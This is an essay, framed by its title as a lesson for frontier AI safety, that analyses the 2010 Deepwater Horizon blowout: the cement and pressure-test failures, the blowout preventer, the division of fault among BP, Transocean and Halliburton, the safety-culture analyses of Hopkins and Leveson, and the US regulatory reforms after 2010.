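# The Deepwater Horizon blowout as a warning for frontier AI safety

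## What happened at the Macondo well, and who was held responsible

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, off Louisiana, had a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas. The oil and gas exploded on the drilling rig above the well, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died and 17 were seriously injured, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf for 87 days.

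Three companies matter most to the story. BP, the British oil company, was the well's operator. It designed the well and directed the work through engineers in Houston and two supervisors on the rig, called well site leaders. Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, and its subsidiary Sperry Drilling kept a technician on board to watch the well's data. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) is the most detailed public account of what they did. Investigators wrote it for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up after the accident.

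### How mud and cement hold back oil

Macondo's main reservoir began about 18,100 feet below sea level, in porous rock under great pressure. Fluid in such rock will push into any hole that reaches it. Drillers hold it back by keeping the hole full of a dense fluid called mud. The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times the fluid's density in pounds per gallon times the column's height in feet. Seawater weighs 8.6 pounds per gallon, and the mud at Macondo weighed about 14.

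If the mud presses less hard than the fluid in the rock, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick. If it presses too hard, the rock cracks and the mud drains into it. As the hole gets deeper, eventually no single mud weight can prevent both problems. The crew then lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement down the inside, out at the bottom and up into the gap between the steel and the rock. Once the cement has set, it should seal off the reservoir without relying on the mud's pressure.

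A barrier is anything that should stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Mud and cement are barriers, and so is a test that would reveal a leak. Another is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed that should seal the well in an emergency. It has to act early because gas expands as it rises. Ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. At Macondo, a pipe about a mile long, called the riser, led from the blowout preventer up to the rig, and no valve on the seabed could stop gas that had already entered the riser.

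### Six centralizers and an unstable cement

In early April the rock at the bottom of the well cracked and drilling mud leaked into it. BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,600. Its engineers then worried mainly about cracking the rock again while pumping cement, so they used little cement, pumped it slowly and lightened it with nitrogen bubbles. They used about 60 barrels in all, which they knew left little margin for error. The plan put the top of the cement 503 feet above the highest layer of oil or gas. The federal minimum was 500 feet, but BP's guidance called for 1,000 unless the team planned to check the cement with sonic instruments.

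The casing also has to hang in the middle of the hole for the cement to work properly. Where the casing leans against the rock, the cement flows up the wide side and leaves a channel of mud on the narrow side, and gas can later travel up that channel. Devices called centralizers hold the casing off the wall. BP's plan of September 2009 would have required at least 16, but the team had bought six. On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked in BP's Houston office, ran a computer model that predicted channels would form with only six, and BP flew 15 more to the rig. These were a different type, held in place by separate collars. John Guide, the BP manager in charge of the well team, decided to use only the original six. He feared that the new ones would slip or jam on the way down, and noted that fitting them would take ten hours.

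Gagliano's last model, on 18 April, predicted channels and a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. BP has since pointed out, correctly, that he assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and used a wrong figure for the reservoir pressure, but the National Commission found that nobody had a more accurate model before the blowout. The engineers at both companies thought that, at worst, they would have to pump more cement later. Neither company appears to have considered that poor centring might make a blowout more likely.

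The bubbles were a separate problem, because the cement may not seal if they merge or escape before it sets. To check for this, a laboratory lets a foamed sample harden in a cylinder and weighs the top and the bottom. Both should have the target density, here 14.5 pounds per gallon. Halliburton ran the test four times.

| Test (2010) | Top (pounds per gallon) | Bottom (pounds per gallon) | National Commission's reading | Did BP have the result before the job? |
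|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | Unstable | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | Unstable | Yes |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | Unstable | No |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | Arguable | No |

Halliburton maintains that its laboratory finished the last test a few hours before pumping began, and that the result was a pass. It offered no witness to show that any engineer had looked at the result. Chevron's laboratory later ran nine tests for the commission with the same kinds of ingredients and could not make a stable foam in any of them.

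The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) cautions that laboratories ran these tests at atmospheric pressure, very different from the conditions at the bottom of the well, which limits what the tests can prove. It also suggests another way the cement could have failed. Plain cement weighing 16.7 pounds per gallon followed the foamed cement down the pipe. Near the surface, where the foam weighed only about 6 pounds per gallon, the heavier cement probably fell into it. That would have left weak, foamy cement at the foot of the casing, where BP wanted the stronger plain cement. Investigators still disagree about how the cement failed, but there is much less doubt that it did, because the crew measured the leak that same afternoon.

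### The negative pressure test

BP planned for the Deepwater Horizon to secure the well and leave, and for a cheaper rig to prepare it for production later. BP's procedure had the crew replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level before setting a second cement plug higher up. By the formula above, this reduces the pressure on the bottom of the well by roughly 2,350 psi. The only barriers left would then be the new cement at the bottom of the well and the blowout preventer, which somebody had to close.

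A negative pressure test creates this state under controlled conditions. The crew fills the drill pipe with seawater and closes the annular preventer, a thick rubber ring in the blowout preventer, around the pipe. This stops the heavy fluid in the riser from pressing on the well. They then open the drill pipe at the top, let the pressure fall to zero, close it again and watch the gauge. In a sound well, the pressure stays at zero and no more fluid comes out. If the pressure builds up again, fluid is pushing in from outside the well. The well had passed two other pressure tests that day, but neither checked the cement at the bottom.

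The crew could measure the well's pressure through two pipes, the drill pipe and a narrow side pipe called the kill line. Both opened into the same closed space, so their gauges should have shown the same pressure. The National Commission compares the pipes to two straws in one glass of water.

Just before 5 p.m. the crew bled the drill pipe but couldn't get the pressure below 260 psi. When they closed the pipe, the pressure climbed to 1,262 psi. They then saw that fluid from the riser was leaking down past the rubber ring, and tightened the ring. The leak could have explained the first reading but not the later ones. The crew bled the pipe again, this time to zero, and let out about 15 barrels, when a calculation would have predicted three to five. The pressure then rose to 773 psi. They bled the pipe a third time, through the kill line. Over the next half hour or so, the pressure in the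 drill pipe rose from zero to 1,400 psi, about what the reservoir would have produced at the surface with no cement in the well.

The men on the rig saw that the 1,400 psi needed explaining. Three BP witnesses recalled that Jason Anderson, Transocean's supervisor on the drill floor, attributed it to a "bladder effect," in which heavy fluid in the riser pressed on the rubber ring from above and the ring passed the pressure on to the well below. They said he had seen it many times. Anderson died in the explosion. Transocean disputes these accounts, but the commission found nothing that contradicts them.

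Every industry expert the commission consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, it would not explain the readings. Pressure caused by a squeeze from above would have disappeared once the crew released it, but this pressure returned three times, so something had to keep supplying it. A squeeze on the space below the ring should also have shown on both gauges.

BP's well site leader, Don Vidrine, had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, the pipe named in BP's permit, without first settling the point. They bled the line's pressure to zero and watched for 30 minutes. Nothing flowed and the gauge stayed at zero, so they accepted the test as a pass, even though the drill pipe was still at 1,400 psi. If both pipes are full of seawater, their pressures can differ like that only when one pipe is blocked, and the gauge on a blocked pipe can read zero whatever the pressure in the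 well.

A likely cause was the buffer BP had used to keep mud and seawater apart. It consisted of 454 barrels of a thick leftover material made for plugging cracks in rock, more than twice the usual volume. Using the material as a buffer allowed BP to discharge it at sea afterwards instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. Some of it had leaked below the ring and may have clogged the kill line, which was about three inches wide. A wrongly closed valve would have had the same effect. The National Academy of Engineering thinks that bleeding the drill pipe once more at the end would probably have revealed the connection to the reservoir.

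Nobody on the rig called shore for advice. At 8:52 p.m., Vidrine spoke with Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston who had the well's data on his screen. Vidrine mentioned trouble with the test and said they had resolved it.

### From seawater to fire

BP and Transocean both later calculated that the pressure at the bottom of the well dropped below that of the reservoir at about 8:50, when the crew had been pumping seawater into the riser for 50 minutes. Oil and gas began to flow into the well.

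The signs were faint at first. From 9:01 the drill pipe pressure rose, although it should have fallen as lighter seawater replaced heavier mud. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for a routine check, but the pressure rose another 250 psi over six minutes. Apparently nobody noticed. The simplest way to detect a problem was to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out, but the crew had to calculate this by hand that evening because they were moving fluid among several tanks. After 9:10 they sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing most of the sensors.

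At 9:30 the driller, Dewey Revette, saw an odd difference between the two gauges and stopped the pumps. The pressure rose by 550 psi in five minutes. The crew bled some off, and the pressure jumped by another 600 psi, much as it had in the afternoon. They discussed it for about ten minutes, but there is no sign that anyone checked whether fluid was coming out of the well. The National Commission concluded that if they had closed the blowout preventer then, the oil and gas would have stayed below it.

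Mud burst onto the rig floor shortly after 9:40. The crew could send the flow over the side or into the mud-gas separator, a device on deck for removing modest amounts of gas from mud. They chose the separator, which was the normal first response in Transocean's handbook, and gas spread over the rig. Sending the flow overboard might not have prevented an explosion, since there was hardly any wind to carry the gas away, but it would probably have given the crew more time. A witness heard one of the rig's engines begin to race, as if it were taking in gas with its air. The first explosion came at 9:49.

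### Why the blowout preventer did not seal the well

Anderson had closed the annular preventer at 9:41, too late for it to seal properly. A few minutes later the crew probably shut the well briefly with rams that close around the drill pipe. But the gas that exploded was already in the riser, so the National Academy of Engineering concludes that a working emergency system would probably not have saved the 11 men. It might have saved the rig, and it would have kept the spill small.

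The Deepwater Horizon had only one blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the hole. Seven minutes after the first explosion, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have triggered the ram, but the blast had apparently destroyed the cables. An automatic system on the seabed should then have triggered it through either of two control units. One may have had a weak battery and the other a miswired valve, though both points are disputed. The crew could not check for either fault because the equipment had no sensors to report them to the rig.

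After salvagers raised the blowout preventer, the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas found a piece of drill pipe caught between its blades, Claims Journal (2011) reported. The pipe had buckled and lay off centre, partly out of the blades' reach. It is less clear when the pipe buckled. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, and its *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) places the buckling in the first minutes of the blowout, while the crew was still fighting for control. Earlier investigators had assumed it happened days later. On the board's account, in Insurance Journal's *Faulty Blowout Preventer Contributed to Deadly BP Spill* (2014), a difference between the pressure inside the pipe and the pressure around it pushed the pipe aside. Closing the rams around the pipe had created that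 difference, so the step that briefly shut the well may also have disabled the last defence.

The board also found miswiring in the control systems. It still thought that the ram had probably fired that night and punctured the bent pipe instead of sealing it, according to *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (Mufson, 2014). Two years earlier, the National Academy of Engineering had thought it more likely that the ram closed on the morning of 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it, and had suspected that the weight of the pipe above caused the bend. Transocean's blowout preventer had passed the required tests, but nobody had ever tested it on a bent pipe in a flowing well, the situation in which the crew needed it.

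### The companies' accounts

BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) was the first inquiry published, and is usually called the Bly report after the company's head of safety, Mark Bly. It describes eight barriers that failed one after another: the cement around the casing, the cement and valves at its foot, the negative pressure test, the watch for inflow, the crew's first response, the routing of the gas, the rig's protection against fire and gas, and the emergency functions of the blowout preventer. This sequence has held up well, but the report's scope was narrow. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP's investigation finds series of failures in Macondo blowout* notes that Bly's team did not examine the spill or the efforts to stop it, and had limited access to witnesses from Transocean and Halliburton. The team also declined to judge the evidence by legal standards of causation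 or liability. The National Commission looked beyond what went wrong in the well and on the rig, and traced all of the technical failures to errors of management.

BP's report attributed many of the eight failures to its contractors, and PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010) reported their anger. Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen, not engineers, and relied on BP to judge the pressure test. The National Commission was not persuaded, because the same crew was supposed to recognise a kick while drilling and the test showed the same signs. Halliburton defended its cement and refused to let the commission question its laboratory staff on the record. In 2011 a federal panel put the chief blame on BP. BP responded, in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011), that every official inquiry had found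 several causes and several responsible parties, including Transocean and Halliburton. In 2014 BP's spokesman was still pointing out that Transocean owned and maintained the blowout preventer. Transocean's spokesman replied, in *Safety board faults key device* (2014), that BP had pleaded guilty to 12 felonies and Transocean to one misdemeanour.

### The ruling and what it cost

In September 2014, Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He found the two contractors negligent and BP grossly negligent, which he took to mean an extreme departure from the care the situation required. He rejected BP's argument that the law also required proof of a culpable state of mind. Barbier based the finding of gross negligence on a series of BP decisions taken together, including drilling the last stretch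 of the well with too little margin between the pressure limits and going ahead without a sonic check of the cement. He gave great weight to the misread pressure test and to the telephone call between Vidrine and Hafle, which was a last chance to catch the mistake. He also found that a desire to save time and money had driven much of BP's conduct.

The finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum civil penalty from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. At the time, the Clean Water Act, the federal law on water pollution, allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the polluter was grossly negligent. In January 2015 Barbier put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, which matches the 134 million gallons given in *The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026).

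BP settled with the federal government and the five Gulf states for $20.8 billion, in an agreement the court approved in 2016. The Clean Water Act penalty made up $5.5 billion of this, or about $1,700 a barrel, which is above the ceiling for ordinary negligence but only 40 percent of the maximum under the ruling. The blowout has cost BP far more than the penalty. Lewis puts the company's payments for the cleanup, legal fees and other reparations at more than $63.4 billion.

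## Why the companies made these decisions

In January 2011 the National Commission blamed the blowout on a "failure of management." It said that BP, Halliburton and Transocean had no reliable way to ensure that someone weighed the risks of a decision, or that people who knew of a problem told those who needed to know. The evidence is in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the commission's final report, *Deep Water*.

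BP required a formal review when its engineers changed a well's design, but usually not when they changed procedures in the last days before the crew carried them out. Its plan for leaving Macondo changed repeatedly in the final week or so. On 12 April, the plan put the second cement plug less than 1,000 feet below the seabed and included no negative pressure test. Two days later, an engineer wrote a version that included the test and called for the crew to set the plug before removing the mud from the riser. By 20 April, the plan was to set the plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, after the crew had replaced all the mud above that depth with seawater. BP's supervisors on the rig first saw this version that morning.

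BP chose the extra depth for a minor reason. It wanted to finish by fitting a lockdown sleeve, which holds the casing in place at the wellhead. Fitting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of force, which the team planned to get by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe underneath. BP's own specialist in these sleeves told the commission he had recommended about 1,300 feet of heavier pipe. The commission found no sign that anyone had formally compared the benefit to the sleeve with the danger of removing so much mud.

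The companies also shared information poorly. BP never told Halliburton how many centralizers it had used, and a Halliburton engineer found out by overhearing a conversation on the rig. Many people at both companies knew the cement job had been difficult, but they mostly did not tell the crew who would test it.

### Decisions that saved time

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout, and it thought a less risky alternative was available in every case. Seven of the decisions saved time, and the commission could not tell whether the other two did.

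| Decision | Less risky alternative available? | Less time than the alternative? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | Saved time | BP on shore |
| Replacing the mud in the riser before setting the second cement plug | Yes | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Not investigating further after the troubling pressure test | Yes | Saved time | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |

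BP skipped the cement evaluation log, a sonic check of the cement. Technicians from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, were already on the rig to run it. BP sent them home because no fluid had leaked into the rock during cementing, which was its main criterion for deciding whether the log was needed. The absence of leaks showed that the cement had not drained away, but it gave little indication of where the cement had ended up, whether mud had left channels in it or whether the foam had stayed stable. The log works better once the cement has fully set, and it cannot examine the cement at the foot of the casing. The commission still thought BP should have run it or found an equivalent, and BP's own investigators agreed.

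The companies were under production pressure, the push of cost, schedule or competition against safety precautions. By the commission's account, the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. But the commission said in a footnote to the list that it could not tell whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. It saw nothing wrong with saving time if the quicker method was equally safe, but objected that nobody at Macondo had to show that it was.

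Oberon Houston, a former BP engineer, told the National Commission that nobody at BP was ever asked to cut corners, but that the company's ferocious attention to costs often led people to do so (*Lessons Learned*, 2011). He was describing a North Sea platform in 2003, so his account is evidence more about BP than about this well.

William Reilly, one of the commission's two chairmen, said in KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) that the pattern of errors had persuaded the commission that the problem was large. The pattern is suggestive, but the list doesn't show how strong the pressure was. The commission chose examples that added risk while potentially saving time, so we should expect most of them to have saved time. A fair count would also include cautious decisions, such as BP's decisions to stop drilling short of its target because the rock was too fragile and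 to fly in extra centralizers, though it later decided against using them.

*BP Blowout* (Brookings, 2016) goes further than the commission, describing a company that cut corners, rushed to close the well and ignored the final test results. "Ignored" is too strong, because the crew argued about the readings and repeated the test. The claim that BP rushed has better support, and the federal judge also found that saving time and money had driven much of the company's conduct.

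### The near miss in the North Sea

Transocean had received a warning four months earlier. On 23 December 2009, the crew of another of its rigs was replacing mud with seawater in a North Sea well. As at Macondo, only one barrier stood between the reservoir and the rig, and the crew had already accepted a negative pressure test on it. The barrier failed anyway and mud poured onto the rig floor, but this crew closed the well in time. Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million.

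Transocean prepared a presentation to warn its staff that "tested barriers can fail." On 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout, it sent a milder written advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. According to Transocean, neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, adds that a Transocean executive responsible for the rig did not hear of the incident until after Macondo, and that the company had issued a similar warning as early as 2001. Outsiders could not have passed the lesson on either, because the incident took eight months to become public, a delay for which Fitzsimmons criticised Britain's safety regulator in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*.

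Transocean has argued that the incident was irrelevant because it happened at a later stage in a well's life and a different kind of barrier failed. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic. That seems right, since the presentation warned against assuming that a well no longer needs close watching once it has passed its test, which is what the Macondo crew assumed that evening. It is unclear whether a slide would have changed their minds, and the commission claimed only that events might have gone differently.

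### Hopkins on the engineers and the crew

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, complained that most of the inquiries described what people did without explaining why it had made sense to them. He tried to explain why in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012).

In Future Media Training's safety film *Macondo Blowout*, Hopkins argues that BP's engineers judged their options by commercial risk, the chance of losing time, money or the well itself. In an email that supports his argument, BP engineer Brett Cocales wrote that the team would "probably be fine" with six centralizers, and that he would rather repair the cement later than have the casing stick on its way down. Both outcomes he compared were expensive delays, and neither was a blowout. But commercial risk and safety risk did overlap. The engineers worried most that cement would leak into the rock, which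 would have cost money and could also have left the reservoir unsealed.

Hopkins's second argument is that the barriers did not fail independently. Engineers rely on several barriers because each one sometimes fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well has four and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together in one well in 10,000. But if people relax the other three whenever they believe the first has worked, a single mistaken belief can defeat them all, and the chance that all four fail rises towards one in ten. Hopkins thinks something like this happened at Macondo. The engineers declared the cement a success, so they skipped the log. The crew expected the well to pass its pressure test, so they looked for ways to explain the bad readings. Once they had accepted the test result, they saw little need to watch the well.

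The evidence is strongest for this last step. At 8:30 p.m. an alarm warned the Sperry technician that too much fluid was coming back. The drillers told him they were emptying another tank into the one he was monitoring. He later testified that this made him unhappy because he could no longer compare the fluid entering the well with the fluid leaving it. He knew he had the right to stop the job, but saw no immediate danger. That afternoon the crew had also pumped mud to a supply ship for nearly four hours, and had dismissed another technician's concern that she could not monitor the well properly. The well was not yet flowing on either occasion, so neither caused the accident, but both support Hopkins's view that the crew thought the dangerous part of the job was over.

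Hopkins also argues that agreement within a group took the place of checking. When Anderson offered the "bladder effect" to explain the pressure, a BP trainee who was present could not recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing. The group then moved on to a second test. Nobody was assigned to stand apart from the discussion and try to prove the group wrong.

BP's structure made such a challenge less likely. Its engineers answered to managers who had to deliver wells on time and within budget, rather than to senior engineers with no stake in the schedule. BP had told its drilling group to cut costs by 7 percent, and bonuses at both BP and Transocean depended heavily on cost. Hopkins believes this created constant pressure to work quickly. The commission's chief counsel accepted that the rig was under time pressure but doubted that the schedule itself explained the rush that evening. We can't tell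 from the bonus plans what any of the men was thinking at eight o'clock.

### Why a low injury rate was no comfort

Four senior managers from BP and Transocean were touring the rig that day and came into the drillers' cabin during the pressure test. At least one of them could see that the crew had a "little bit of a problem." The tour moved on, and the senior Transocean man on the rig stayed to help. Earlier, one of the visitors, an experienced driller, had talked to a worker who was pumping mud to the supply ship. He asked about the dangers to the worker, but not whether the transfer was preventing anyone from monitoring the well. Hopkins's *Management walk-arounds* uses the visit as an example of how managers reduce safety to "slips, trips and falls" when they should also ask about the hazards that can destroy a rig.

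Safety specialists distinguish process safety, the prevention of rare, large accidents, from the prevention of everyday injuries. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. In 2009 BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. During the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170, and its pipelines in Alaska leaked 212,252 gallons of oil. Falls and cuts happen often enough for managers to count and reduce them, but preventing them doesn't repair a corroded pipe or a badly cemented well.

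This distinction is central to the third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The board warned that even years without an incident do not rule one out tomorrow, and it recommended that companies measure the condition of their barriers instead of waiting to count accidents. For example, a company might track how quickly crews detect kicks, or how often they change a procedure without reviewing the risk.

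The board also found a gap between written procedures and actual work. BP and Transocean both had risk policies stricter than the law required, but they did not apply them properly at Macondo. BP never put the well through its own process for assessing major accident risks. Transocean had commissioned a survey of its rigs that covered the Deepwater Horizon about five weeks before the blowout. The reviewers thought the rig "relatively strong" in many areas of safety management, but 46 percent of the crew members surveyed believed that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Some Transocean crews also found the safety manual hard to navigate and said that it did not clearly separate requirements from instructions for meeting them.

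The board concluded that directors at both companies did not oversee major accident risk closely enough. Hopkins had deliberately left top leaders out of his earlier book, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Latest Andrew Hopkins book focusses on engineering decisions* (2012), although he thought their role in preventing accidents could hardly be overstated. The case against the directors is more indirect than the case against the engineers, because it shows what the directors failed to ask about but cannot show that asking would have changed a test in the Gulf.

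### Leveson's model of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, served on the panel that reviewed BP's safety after Texas City. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) explains her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson argues that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact in a way that nobody has controlled. She therefore objects to describing an accident as a chain of failures, each leading to the next, as many investigators do.

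In her model, a controller is a person, organisation or machine that tries to keep a process within safe limits through control actions, such as opening a valve or giving an order. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the state of the process, and the process model is the controller's picture of that state. Controllers form a hierarchy in which a company supervises its crew and a regulator supervises the company. Accidents happen when control at one or more levels is inadequate, often because a controller's process model no longer matches reality.

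These terms fit the decision to replace the mud in the riser after the pressure test. The controller was Don Vidrine, BP's supervisor on duty, and the control action was letting the crew go ahead, which was dangerous unless the cement had sealed the well. The feedback came from two gauges that disagreed. In Vidrine's process model, the well was sealed, and he kept that model despite the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe because he attributed the pressure to the "bladder effect".

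BP's engineers in Houston could also have stopped the work. But the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that nobody on shore had to examine the test results before the crew continued. BP had not given the rig a detailed procedure for the test, and it either had no policy requiring a call to shore about confusing data or did not enforce one. This suggests a more specific remedy than better judgement. BP could have forbidden the crew to remove the mud until someone outside the group had seen and approved both readings.

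The model also shows where feedback was missing. The blowout preventer could confirm to the rig that it had received a command, but it had no sensors to show whether the rams had moved, so the crew had no direct way of knowing whether they had closed.

STAMP adds no new facts about Macondo. It is limited as an explanation because almost any accident looks like inadequate control once investigators know how it ended, and because the model does not rank the failures by importance. It is more useful to someone designing a rig or a procedure, who can ask in advance what each controller needs to know.

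### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All four explanations trace the mistakes on the rig to how the companies organised the work, and none depends on anyone having been reckless. They imply that replacing the men without changing how the work was organised would have left much of the danger in place.

The commission and Hopkins disagree about the crew's last chance to prevent the blowout. The commission thought that when the drillers saw the odd pressures at about 9:30 p.m., they should have checked for flow at once and closed the well if they found any. Hopkins thought it was reasonable to investigate first, because odd pressures have many causes, and that the men ran out of time. The commission's view is more convincing, because a flow check is itself a way of investigating, and the same difference between the gauges had appeared earlier that evening, during the pressure test.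 But Hopkins is right that by then the crew had lost most of the information that would have made the danger obvious.

The accounts also place the main fault at different levels. The commission focused on communication and the review of decisions, Hopkins on engineers and their incentives, and the Chemical Safety Board on everything from the drill floor to the boardroom. Leveson's hierarchy includes all these levels. She objects to the model of barriers failing in a row, which Hopkins uses, but in practice he comes close to her position because his main point is that the barriers at Macondo were never independent.

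These explanations share the weakness of starting from a well that blew out. Showing that poor reviews or cost-based bonuses cause blowouts would require comparing Macondo with the wells, possibly a great many, where the companies worked in the same way without a blowout.

### Was the whole industry at fault?

The commission concluded that the mistakes at Macondo "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry," as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Randall Luthi rejected that conclusion. He had directed the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that policed offshore safety, from 2007 to 2009, and by 2011 he was president of the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group. In Snow's *Spill panel* (2011), he pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident, and he denied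 that this was luck.

Luthi's figures do show that a disaster on this scale was rare. They rule out a risk as high as one in 100 that an ordinary deep-water well would end like Macondo. But they give only a rough idea of how rare such disasters are. One disaster in 14,000 wells is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true risk anywhere from about one in 2,500 to one in 550,000. If companies drilled 100 such wells a year, the higher risk would mean a disaster about every 25 years on average, and the lower risk one about every 5,500 years.

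Even this calculation assumes that all the wells carried the same risk. Most wells in the Gulf are in 1,000 feet of water or less, while Macondo was under a mile of water, in rock that BP knew little about. The record of thousands of easier wells is therefore weak evidence about the risk of the hardest ones. A clean record can also be due to luck rather than good practice, because a well with several barriers will usually survive the failure of one or two. The crew in the North Sea made much the same mistake as the crew at Macondo, but their well would have counted as a disaster-free well in a record like Luthi's.

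Near misses and smaller accidents are better evidence because there are more of them. A 2007 MMS study had already identified cementing problems as one of the most significant factors in blowouts between 1992 and 2006. In August 2009 the Montara well blew out off Australia after its cement failed, and leaked for two and a half months. Halliburton had done the cementing there too, although the Australian inquiry held the operator responsible and declined to criticise Halliburton.

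The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both (Morse, *BP Deepwater Horizon*). This suggests that something about working in the United States made the job more dangerous. But a death rate in years without a major disaster mostly reflects individual accidents, so it is open to the same objection as BP's injury rate.

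The evidence shows that BP was not the only company at fault. Transocean and Halliburton also made serious mistakes, and both worked for many other oil companies. But the evidence does not show that every operator was as careless. The commission held up the safety cultures of ExxonMobil and Shell as examples for the rest of the industry, though it had only the testimony of the companies' heads to go on.

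## Regulators, safety cases and industry self-policing

The government had a chance to question BP's plan to set the second cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. Minerals Management Service (MMS) rules required the top of the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed. On 16 April 2010 BP asked for permission to go deeper, and an MMS engineer approved the request the same day.

### What was wrong at the MMS

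The MMS had several different problems, some much more closely linked to the blowout than others. People often call all of them regulatory capture, though the term means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a conflict of interest because, from 1982, it leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the revenue and also policed safety. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes the National Commission's conclusion that combining leasing with safety "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals." The Commission was judging how the agency worked over many years. Investigators did not show that anyone at the MMS approved a step at Macondo for the sake of revenue.

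The lack of expertise at MMS was more directly linked to the blowout. The National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023), part of a later study of offshore safety, includes the findings of the commission's chief counsel. He found that the rules had little relevance to the technical and management problems at Macondo, and that MMS staff lacked the training or experience to judge the project's overall risk. According to *Lessons Learned*, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement, and none at all on negative pressure tests, so a crew could misread the most important test without breaking any rule about it.

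The Interior Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had also reported in 2008 that about a third of the staff of an MMS royalty office near Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with people from the industry. A May 2010 report from the Inspector General's office described inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who had accepted football tickets and hunting trips. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. But investigators did not connect the gifts to the blowout. The Denver office sold oil and gas and did not inspect rigs, and a district office other than Lake Charles handled Macondo.

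The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found no compelling evidence that the MMS had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. That judgment is too generous, given the conduct of the inspector in Lake Charles.

The way the agency got its rules is better evidence of capture. For years Interior had adopted safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which has great technical knowledge but is also the oil industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards were increasingly the "lowest common denominator," a level almost every operator could easily reach. API also led the resistance when the MMS tried to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, and it opposed changes to the rule on reporting incidents. None of this required bribery, because the agency had too few experts of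 its own and had come to depend on the industry to tell it what was safe.

### The reforms after 2010

Interior took the revenue work away from the agency in October 2010. A year later, the department divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that the split put a safety official in the department's regular leadership meetings. Before that, offshore safety had usually come up only after an incident.

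The commission wanted Congress to write the reforms into law so that later administrations could not easily change them. Congress never did, as commission member Fran Ulmer complained in *‘We are much less safe.’ 4 lessons from Deepwater Horizon* (Richards, 2020).

In 2010 Interior also began to require a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), in which a company sets out how it will identify hazards, train people and control changes to its procedures. A later rule added audits by accredited outsiders. The National Academies call SEMS potentially the most significant reform after Macondo, but the third round of audits, about ten years after the blowout, found that companies' commitment to it was still uneven. BSEE could require SEMS only of operators, although contractors, which at Macondo included Transocean and Halliburton, account for 80 to 85 percent of the hours worked offshore.

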